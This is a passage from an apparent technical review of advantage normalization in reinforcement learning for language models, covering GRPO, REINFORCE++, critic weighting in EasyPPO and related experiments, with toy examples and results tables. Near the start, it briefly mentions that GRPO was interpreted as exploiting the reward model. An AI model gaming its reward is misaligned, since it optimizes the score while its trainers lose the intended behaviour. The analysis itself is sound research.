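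| Mathematics with Python tools, average of five benchmarks | Automatic check | 22.6 | 24.1 (with baseline) |

The first row is the most relevant to RLHF. Hu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 20,000 prompts, using a reward model fitted to about 700,000 human comparisons. One response per prompt with a global baseline did as well as GRPO with four responses per prompt, and better than REINFORCE Leave One Out, which scored 44.6. This result is hard to reconcile with the prediction that prompt offsets make a global baseline especially bad in RLHF. This reward model's prompt offsets may have been small compared with the spread of its scores within each prompt, or the greater variety of prompts may have compensated for the noise. Measuring the mean and spread of the scores for each prompt would help distinguish these explanations.

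GRPO also moved away from the reference policy faster in that experiment, which Hu and colleagues interpreted as a sign that it was exploiting the reward model. But normalization may not be the cause, because GRPO normally puts the KL penalty in the loss, while the one-response variant puts it in the reward.

In the tool-use experiment, ordinary PPO with a critic scored 21.9, below both other methods. About 70% of the top method's lead over GRPO comes from AIME 2025, one of the five benchmarks. The methods again differ in their KL penalty.

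The most dramatic result comes from training on only 30 AIME problems. GRPO reached 95% on those problems and 0% on the next year's, while REINFORCE++ reached 71% and 2.5%. With 16 attempts per problem, the next-year scores rose to 0.4% for GRPO and 40% for REINFORCE++. These 16-attempt scores look odd, because solving one problem out of 30 would already give 3.3%, and a rise from 2.5% to 40% requires nearly every solved problem to have been solved exactly once in 16 attempts. The test is therefore weak evidence. The one-response variant also collapsed at 35 billion parameters in the S3AC experiments.

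### Group or batch statistics?

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, tested the mean and the standard deviation separately. They trained 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models without a critic on sets of 5,000 mathematics problems. Each batch contained 128 prompts with eight responses per prompt.

The first experiment used the batch mean as the baseline and compared training with and without division by the batch standard deviation. On easy problems, the policy soon answered almost everything correctly, so the standard deviation of the rewards fell quickly and dividing by it made training unstable. Accuracy was better without the division. On hard problems, the standard deviation stayed high and dividing by it made little difference.

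They then used the group mean as the baseline and found that dividing by the batch's standard deviation worked better than dividing by the group's. They recommend this combination, which is essentially REINFORCE++ with baseline. Hu and colleagues cite the result as third-party validation, although Jian Hu is an author of both papers. They also cite ScaleRL, a large set of ablations by another team, in which batch-level normalization worked slightly better than prompt-level.

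Liu and colleagues also report that batch normalization gave more stable gains when rewards were on a larger scale. The normalization formula alone can't explain this, because rewards of 0 and 1 produce the same normalized advantages as rewards of −1 and 1, so something else in the training setup must depend on the scale. For REINFORCE++, which Hu and colleagues say works best with rewards of −1 and 1, it is probably the KL penalty, which has less influence when the rewards are larger.

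Batch statistics also have some theoretical support. *SeeUPO* (2026) proves, for its own kind of policy update, that normalizing all advantages with the same constants leaves the best policy unchanged, while factors that vary by prompt break the convergence guarantee.

A shared constant can still work poorly when a batch mixes very different sources. *Dr. MAS* (2026) trained several language-model agents with different roles on a search task, each with its own weights. Normalizing with statistics pooled over all agents worked worst. Using a separate mean or a separate standard deviation for each agent brought large improvements, and using both worked best.

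### The case against normalization

*Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) argues that normalizing advantages is a mistake even with a good critic. As the policy approaches the optimum, its advantages should shrink toward zero, and the updates should shrink with them. Dividing the advantages by their standard deviation prevents this.

To see how strong the effect is, suppose rewards are 1 or 0, every prompt has the same success rate $p$, and the critic predicts $p$ exactly. The standard deviation of the advantages is then $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$.

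| Success rate | Standard deviation | Failure, raw advantage | Failure, normalized | Success, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | −0.50 | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 0.30 | −0.90 | −3.0 | 0.33 |
| 99% | 0.10 | −0.99 | −9.9 | 0.10 |
| 99.9% | 0.03 | −1.00 | −31.6 | 0.03 |

At a success rate of 99%, normalization multiplies every advantage by ten, including any error from the critic, so a prediction error of 0.05 becomes an error of 0.5. The signal-to-noise ratio within the batch doesn't change, but the policy update is ten times as large, at least under plain gradient descent.

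Qi and colleagues tested advantage normalization on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with 1,460 mathematics problems that the model could already solve. A sound algorithm should fit such a small set almost perfectly. Each of the 1,500 iterations used 1,024 responses, split into four minibatches. The policy reached similar rewards on the training problems with and without normalization. But the range of normalized advantages kept widening (see table), while raw advantages stayed small. The run without normalization did better on AIME 2025, which the researchers used to monitor overfitting.

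Adam weakens this explanation, though. Training runs for 1,500 iterations of four minibatches each, or 6,000 updates. If the gradient shrank steadily to a tenth of its size over that time, Adam with $\beta_2=0.999$ would still take steps a little over half as long at the end as at the start. Raw advantages therefore don't make the updates fade out the way the explanation suggests. They do preserve the difference between neighboring batches, so a batch with five failures counts about five times as much as a batch with one.

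The second objection is that subtracting the batch mean can turn a small positive advantage negative, which Qi and colleagues say hampers exploration. The sign can flip, as it did for prompt B when the critic was wrong about A. But when the critic's estimates are too low on every prompt, subtracting the mean restores the correct signs. The claim about exploration is also doubtful, because Chung and colleagues found in bandit experiments that *lower* advantages kept a policy trying other actions. The experiment removed mean subtraction and division by the standard deviation together, so it can't show whether sign flips did any harm.

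Removing normalization is the fourth of six changes in the full recipe. The first replaces PPO's limit on the probability ratio with a limit on the change in the probability itself, which stopped the training reward from collapsing. The second confines the critic's predictions to the range of possible rewards, because an ordinary value head predicted values outside it. The third trains the critic on actual outcomes, as VC-PPO does. The optional fifth change shows the critic the reference answer, which sped up learning but worsened overfitting on the small dataset. The sixth sets $\lambda$ to $1-1/(\alpha L)$ for a response of $L$ tokens, so that the final reward has about the same weight at the first token of long and short responses.

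In a larger ablation, Qi and colleagues started from a successful run on about 40,000 problems and put normalization back. The advantages grew again, but less than in the small test, and the run without normalization did only modestly better. They suggest training had not yet converged, and they still recommend raw advantages as the default.

The complete recipe also beat a strong critic-based baseline on two 30-billion-parameter models, and on open-ended prompts that a judge model scored against a rubric. That baseline used both normalization and an unbounded critic, so these results don't isolate the effect of either. The bounded critic needs a known reward range, which a reward model with arbitrary offsets doesn't have.

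### Why do the results disagree?

*Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on its first reasoning model, compared normalizing advantages over a minibatch, normalizing them over a group and not normalizing them, and found no significant difference in benchmark performance or in how response length grew. Mistral kept minibatch normalization.

The success rate probably explains most of the disagreement. Normalization hurt on the easy problems of Liu and colleagues and on the 1,460 solvable problems of Qi and colleagues. It made little difference on hard problems and only a modest one in the run that hadn't converged. Mistral designed its training to avoid the success rates at which normalization does harm. It discarded groups whose responses were all correct or all wrong, and in the main run it switched to harder problems as the model improved. This should keep the standard deviation from shrinking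 much, and Adam largely cancels division by a nearly constant number.

Batch size matters more as failures become rarer. At a success rate of 99%, a minibatch of 256 responses contains two or three failures on average. If it contains only one, that failure gets a normalized advantage of −16. If it contains five, each gets −7. In a batch of 4,096, the number of failures is usually between about 35 and 47, and each gets between −9 and −11. Mistral's main run used batches of roughly 2,000 to 8,000 responses, and for the later ablations the team used each batch as a single minibatch.

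Whether normalization helps also depends on the type of reward. With rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation must fall toward zero as the policy approaches perfect accuracy. A learned reward model's scores have no such ceiling and can keep varying as long as the policy writes varied responses. But when scores are continuous, the standard deviation within a *group* can be tiny. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) used graded rewards and found that training improved faster when it subtracted the group mean and multiplied by a fixed factor of 6 than when it divided by the group's standard deviation.

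With a learned reward model, batch normalization could even help while the critic is still learning the prompt offsets. If the critic predicts 5 for both toy prompts, the advantages have a standard deviation of 5.05, nearly all of it error. Once the critic is exact, the standard deviation falls to 0.72. Normalization therefore gives the real difference between A's two responses seven times as much weight after the critic has learned the offsets as before. Without normalization, Adam's running average would still contain the large early gradients, and its steps could be too short for hundreds of updates. Pretraining the critic would avoid most of this problem. We can't tell how much the problem matters from the experiments of Qi and colleagues, Liu and colleagues and Mistral, because none of them trained a critic on rewards with arbitrary offsets.

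## Why can one scale factor not equalize prompts?

The scores of prompt A's two responses lie five times as far apart as those of prompt B's, and every global step so far has left that ratio at five. The proof takes one line. Let $\sigma(x)$ be the within-prompt spread of prompt $x$, and let $\mu$ and $\sigma$ be a mean and standard deviation that all prompts share. Replacing each score $r$ by $(r-\mu)/\sigma$ turns $\sigma(x)$ into $\sigma(x)/\sigma$, so for any two prompts

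$$\frac{\sigma(x_1)/\sigma}{\sigma(x_2)/\sigma} = \frac{\sigma(x_1)}{\sigma(x_2)}.$$

Neither a separate baseline for each prompt nor a critic that makes a new prediction at every token equalizes the scale of advantages across prompts, because both only subtract. Multiplying all of a prompt's rewards by some factor also multiplies the true values, and therefore an exact critic's advantages, by that factor.

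| Treatment | Prompt A | Prompt B | Ratio of spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 11 and 9 | 0.2 and −0.2 | 5 |
| Whitening with the global mean and standard deviation | 1.19 and 0.79 | −0.95 and −1.03 | 5 |
| Exact critic | 1 and −1 | 0.2 and −0.2 | 5 |
| Exact critic, then advantage normalization | 1.39 and −1.39 | 0.28 and −0.28 | 5 |
| Each prompt's own mean and spread | 1 and −1 | 1 and −1 | 1 |

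Clipping the whitened scores at a limit of 1 reduces the ratio to 4.2, but only as a side effect. Adam would even out the two prompts in the toy policy, where each prompt has its own logit, because it rescales each weight's gradient separately. But prompts in a language model share weights, so Adam can only rescale their combined gradient.

### What the global standard deviation measures

The shared divisor also has a problem of its own, which is that it depends on the prompt offsets. Write $\mu(x)$ for the mean score of prompt $x$. By the law of total variance,

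$$\sigma^2 = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma(x)^2\big] + \mathrm{Var}_x\big(\mu(x)\big).$$

For the toy prompts, the first term is 0.52, the average of the within-prompt variances 1 and 0.04. The second is 25, because the prompt means of 10 and 0 are each 5 away from the global mean. The global standard deviation is therefore $\sqrt{25.52}=5.05$, but it would be only $\sqrt{0.52}=0.72$ if the two prompts had the same mean.

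If a project normalizes the scores before adding the KL penalty, the difference in means therefore makes the reward seven times weaker relative to a fixed $\beta$. The next table shows the effect on the optimal policy for prompt B, with a $\beta$ of 0.05 and a reference policy that picks each response half the time.

| Difference between the mean scores of A and B | Global standard deviation | Optimal probability of B's better response |
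|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.72 | Over 99.99% |
| 10 | 5.05 | 83% |
| 20 | 10.03 | 69% |

All three reward models fit the comparisons equally well, yet they lead to different optimal policies. So offsets that cancel in the expected gradient can still affect training through the scale. A value head can't undo this, because the scores have already shrunk by the time it learns from them. (Token-level whitening avoids this problem.)

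How much this matters depends on the share of the variance that comes from differences between prompts. If the share is one half, the standard deviation is 1.4 times what it would be without those differences. In the toy example, the share is 98%. Published statistics for reward models usually pool all prompts, so the share can't be calculated from them.

A team can avoid the inflation by estimating only the first term. It samples two responses to each prompt in a calibration set and computes

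$$\hat\sigma_w^2 = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))^2\big].$$

Every offset cancels in the difference, so this gives 0.72 for the toy prompts regardless of their means. It sets a sensible overall scale but leaves A's spread five times B's.

### Unequal spread in the critic

A critic that has learned every prompt's mean still gets much larger gradients from some prompts than from others. Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *EasyPPO*, analyze a value head that is a linear function of the network's features, $V(s)=w^\top h(s)$. For a sampled return $R$, the gradient of half the squared error is $(V(s)-R)\,h(s)$. Its average squared length is

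$$\|h(s)\|^2\Big[\big(V(s)-\mathbb{E}[R\mid s]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(R\mid s)\Big].$$

As in the critic's loss, the first term is the prediction error. The second term, the squared within-prompt spread, is noise in the returns. This noise averages out over enough samples, but in a finite batch it changes weights that all prompts share.

The left half of the table gives the bracketed term for the toy prompts. The right half gives it after multiplying each prompt's gradient by $1/\sigma(x)$, the correction Zhou and colleagues propose.

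| Critic | A, unweighted | B, unweighted | A, weighted | B, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts 5 for both prompts | 26 | 25.04 | 26 | 626 |
| Off by 0.5 on both | 1.25 | 0.29 | 1.25 | 7.25 |
| Exact | 1 | 0.04 | 1 | 1 |

While the critic still has large offsets to learn, A and B produce gradients of about the same size. Once the critic's predictions are exact, the remaining gradients are only noise, but A's squared gradient is 25 times B's. Noise from A can cause an error in the prediction for B, and even a small error can give both of B's responses advantages of the same sign.

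Zhou and colleagues looked for this pattern in Qwen3.5-9B, which they trained on programming problems with graded scores. At three points in training, they took 32 responses to each of 16 prompts and computed the critic's gradient for every response. Prompts with more variable returns tended to produce larger gradients, and the trend was stronger later in training, as the formula predicts. The trend also appeared on mathematics problems with right-or-wrong rewards, though less uniformly.

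EasyPPO multiplies each prompt's critic loss by a weight proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\max\{\hat\sigma(x),\,\varepsilon\}},$$

scaled so that the weights in a batch average 1. It estimates $\hat\sigma(x)$ from the 16 or 32 responses that it samples for each prompt anyway. The floor $\varepsilon$ keeps the weight finite when all the returns are equal. The weighting doesn't change the best prediction for any prompt, which is still the mean return, but it changes how much each prompt contributes to the shared weights.

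The weighting is risky in RLHF before the critic has learned the offsets. In the top row of the table, it makes B's squared gradient 24 times A's, because an error of 5 is very large compared with B's spread. Zhou and colleagues train the critic alone for 30 steps before they start updating the policy, and this warm-up would probably matter more with a learned reward model.

The weights also bias the critic slightly, because the same responses determine both the weight and the target. Suppose the policy solves a problem 10% of the time and each group has 16 responses. Every response fails in about 19% of groups, and these groups get about twice the weight of groups with one success. If the other weights in the batch stay about the same, the critic's best prediction falls from 0.10 to about 0.07. The bias should mostly disappear when scores are roughly normal, because the mean and standard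 deviation of a normal sample are independent.

EasyPPO makes two other changes. The first concerns responses that reach the length limit, which many projects leave out of training because their rewards are unreliable. If the critic's training also leaves them out, the critic learns the mean reward of finished responses. Zhou and colleagues prove that the policy gradient then maximizes reward among finished responses and does not directly encourage the policy to finish. Suppose half of the responses finish with an average reward of 0.6 and the rest get 0. The finished responses have an average advantage of zero under this critic, but 0.3 under a critic trained on all responses. In one run with a critic trained only on finished responses, the share of unfinished responses approached 100%. EasyPPO therefore drops unfinished responses from the policy update but keeps them for the critic.

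The second change splits each batch into four minibatches for the critic, so an outlier that triggers gradient clipping shrinks the contribution of only a quarter of the responses.

The next table gives the best validation scores on the programming problems (FrontierCS), AIME 2024, and questions that need several rounds of search (Search-R1).

| Method | FrontierCS | AIME 2024 | Search-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
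| PPO | 12.9 | 64.1 | 39.5 |
| PPO, unfinished responses dropped for the policy only | 13.9 | 60.7 | 41.7 |
| HL-Gauss PPO | 10.4 | 63.1 | 42.3 |
| VAPO | 5.6 | 54.9 | 40.4 |
| EasyPPO | 14.8 | 65.5 | 43.2 |

These scores come from one run per method and task, and EasyPPO combines all three changes, so they are weak evidence about the effect of the weighting. A separate test on FrontierCS is more informative. Without weighting, performance dropped and then recovered with one minibatch, but collapsed and stayed down with four. With weighting, both setups kept their gains. Zhou and colleagues also repeated EasyPPO and the method in the table's second row three times each on FrontierCS. None of the EasyPPO runs collapsed, while two of the other three did, though the two methods differ in the number of minibatches as well as the weighting.

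The case for weighting is therefore fairly good when scores are graded, which is also the setting closest to a learned reward model. The main obstacle in RLHF is compute, because estimating each prompt's standard deviation requires sampling a group of responses to it. With 16 responses, the estimate has a relative error of about 18%, and with two it is too noisy to be useful for a single prompt.

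### Are equal scales desirable?

EasyPPO leaves the policy's advantages alone, so A's remain five times B's. Whether that is a fault depends on what the spread means.

If spread measures strength of preference, prompts should keep their different scales. Under the Bradley–Terry model, score gaps are log-odds of preference, so A's gap of 2 means 88% agreement and B's gap of 0.4 means 60%. Dividing each prompt's scores by its own spread gives both prompts a gap of 2, which treats a nearly even split among labelers as a strong preference. The policy then moves equally far from the reference policy on both prompts, although people have only a weak preference between the responses to B.

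But agreement is only a rough measure of strength. B's 60% could mean that every labeler is almost indifferent. It could also mean that 60% of labelers strongly prefer one response and 40% strongly prefer the other, or that many labelers couldn't judge the responses and guessed. If a fraction $\eta$ of the labels are coin tosses and the remaining labels favor the better response with probability $q$, the observed agreement is

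$$\tfrac12 + (1-\eta)\big(q-\tfrac12\big).$$

If 20% of labels are random, a true reward gap of 2 shrinks to 1.4. Shrinking it to B's 0.4 would take 74% random labels, so guessing alone is unlikely to explain a difference this large between prompts. But noise could easily explain a smaller part of it. Labelers can compare two greetings in seconds, while checking two long proofs takes time and expertise, so labels for proofs may be more random. The scores for the proofs would then be too close together, and PPO would learn too little from the prompts that are hardest to label.

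Noise at the same rate on every prompt would do much less damage. At 20% it multiplies A's gap by 0.71 and B's by 0.80, and changing $\beta$ can compensate for most of that. The argument for separate scales depends on noise that differs between prompts, which can't be detected from single comparisons. Asking the same labeler twice would help separate stable disagreement from guessing. Telling guessing from indifference would also require asking how strong the preference is.

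### Dividing by each prompt's own spread

GRPO equalizes the scales in any case. For a group of responses to the same prompt, it sets

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_N)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_N)}.$$

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses whose scores differ by $g$, and a toy policy picks the better one with probability $p$. The expected gradient on the policy's logit is $g\,p(1-p)$, and the standard deviation of the scores within the prompt is $g\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Dividing the gradient by the standard deviation leaves $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the scores affect the result only through their order, not the size of the gap.

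| Probability of the better response | Gradient for A | Gradient for B | Gradient for either after division | Factor applied to A | Factor applied to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1 | 5 |
| 90% | 0.18 | 0.036 | 0.30 | 1.7 | 8.3 |
| 99% | 0.020 | 0.004 | 0.10 | 5 | 25 |

The factor also grows as the policy becomes more certain, so the same two responses get larger rewards late in training than at the start. With rewards of 0 and 1, exact division by the spread changes the objective from the prompt's success rate $p$ to $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. Raising the success rate from 98% to 99%, or from 1% to 2%, then counts about four times as much as raising it from 50% to 51%.

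Dr. GRPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, avoids this reweighting by not dividing advantages by their standard deviation. Zhou and colleagues cite its finding that the division can give too much weight to prompts with little variance. They note that EasyPPO uses similar weights, but only in the critic's loss. There, the weights don't change each prompt's target, whereas in the policy's loss they change which prompt takes priority when an update helps one and hurts another.

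Graded rewards make the problem worse. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, a language model checks a list of criteria one by one and gives each full, half or no credit. The reward combines these results with a score out of ten for the whole response and, where possible, automatic checks of explicit requirements. With ten equally weighted criteria, no automatic checks, and equal weight on the criteria and the overall score, half a credit on one criterion changes the reward by 0.025.

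The table compares two groups of eight responses, seven in each with a reward of 0.8. The last column uses the study's alternative, which subtracts the group mean from each reward and multiplies the difference by 6.

| Reward of the eighth response | Its advantage with division | Its advantage with the fixed factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.825 | 2.6 | 0.13 |
| 0.3 | −2.6 | −2.6 |

With division, a half-credit difference on one criterion has as much influence as a serious failure. Since the judge is a language model, a difference that small could well be noise. This may be why the study's reward improved faster with the fixed factor. The study didn't use a reward model trained on human comparisons, but its graded scores are more like such a model's output than right-or-wrong scores are.

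*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* also divides by a standard deviation taken from each prompt's running record. A single unusual batch affects this divisor less than it affects GRPO's. In training for more attractive images, the method drew 256 images per iteration across 45 prompts, or about six per prompt, so the records filled up quickly. The paper reports no run without the division, so its good results don't show that the division helped.

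### The defense from curvature

The best theoretical argument for dividing by each prompt's spread concerns speed. Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, point out that gradient ascent can take longer steps where the objective is less curved. They study rewards of 0 and 1 with one correct answer per prompt, and a simplified policy whose logits are linear in fixed features. If $p_i$ is the success rate on prompt $i$, $J_i$ its expected reward and $X$ a bound on the size of the features, then

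$$\|\nabla^2 J_i\| \le 4X^2\,p_i(1-p_i).$$

The left-hand side measures curvature, and the right-hand side is proportional to the variance of the reward. Dividing by the variance would not account for the higher curvature that the policy can reach in a long step. At a success rate of 1%, for example, the steps that Ge and colleagues consider can raise the rate to about 6%, where the variance is more than five times as large. Their bound on the curvature over the whole region that such a step can reach is proportional to the standard deviation, which is what GRPO divides by.

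From this they derive a bound on how quickly the gradient shrinks during training. GRPO's bound equals that of the undivided method multiplied by 2.5 times the average within-prompt standard deviation, so GRPO has the better bound when that average is below 0.4. If every prompt had the same success rate, that rate would have to be below 20% or above 80% for GRPO's bound to be better. The proof compares guarantees, not actual speeds, and assumes exact gradients and no interference between prompts. In a real run, Ge and colleagues found that the gradients of different prompts were nearly orthogonal at first but overlapped more and more as training went on.

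The curvature argument applies only partly to learned rewards. In the toy policy, A's objective is five times as curved as B's at the same $p$, so a learning rate that is safe for A is lower than necessary for B. But this is a problem only if each prompt's objective should be maximized as fast as possible. Without a KL penalty or interference between prompts, the order in which prompts improve hardly matters, because every prompt can reach its own maximum. RLHF has both, so a larger weight on B changes the final policy as well as the speed of training.

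Ge and colleagues compared three ways of scaling the advantages, all with the group mean as the baseline. The first three columns of results are for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on grade-school math problems (GSM8K). The last column gives a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the problems it was trained on, 68% of which it could solve at the start of training. Each figure is an average over three seeds.

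| Divisor | GSM8K, easy | GSM8K, hard | MATH, level 2 | 7B, training problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each prompt's standard deviation | 97.2% | 87.1% | 58.3% | 85.9% |
| Standard deviation of the minibatch | 96.1% | 85.3% | 55.7% | 85.4% |
| None | 95.1% | 84.2% | 54.1% | 86.1% |

Separate divisors improved the smaller model's results by 2 to 4 points over no division but made no clear difference for the larger model. In another run with the 7B model on harder problems, they beat no division by about 6 points on a competition benchmark, but that run had a single seed. Liu, Liu and colleagues, however, found that dividing by the batch's standard deviation worked better than dividing by the group's. With right-or-wrong rewards, neither choice seems to have a large or reliable advantage.

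Binary rewards limit how much dividing by each group's standard deviation can change the relative weights of prompts. With eight responses per prompt, a group whose rewards are all equal contributes nothing under any of the three methods. Any other group has between one and seven successes, so its divisor is between 0.33 and 0.5, and division can weight one prompt at most about 1.5 times as heavily as another. Scores from a learned reward model have no such limit. The ratio between divisors is 5 for the toy prompts, and it can be far larger when a group's scores are nearly identical. The experiments of Ge and colleagues are therefore weak evidence that separate divisors would be safe in RLHF, and the theory does not account for strength of preference. Unless a project has evidence that label noise differs between prompts, keeping the unequal spreads looks like the better default for the policy.

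Ge and colleagues also propose IS-GRPO, which keeps the balance between prompts while giving their updates similar sizes. It divides each prompt's advantages by the prompt's standard deviation but samples prompts in proportion to that standard deviation, so the two effects cancel on average. For the toy prompts, training would sample A five times as often as B and use advantages of 1 and −1 for both, so A would still have five times B's total influence. On the 7B training problems, IS-GRPO reached 87.1%, one point above the run without division, whose standard deviation across seeds was 0.6 points. Part of this lead probably comes from sampling fewer prompts the model had already solved. With a learned reward model, IS-GRPO would need a running estimate of every prompt's standard deviation, and it would rarely sample prompts whose standard deviation is small only because their labels were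 noisy.
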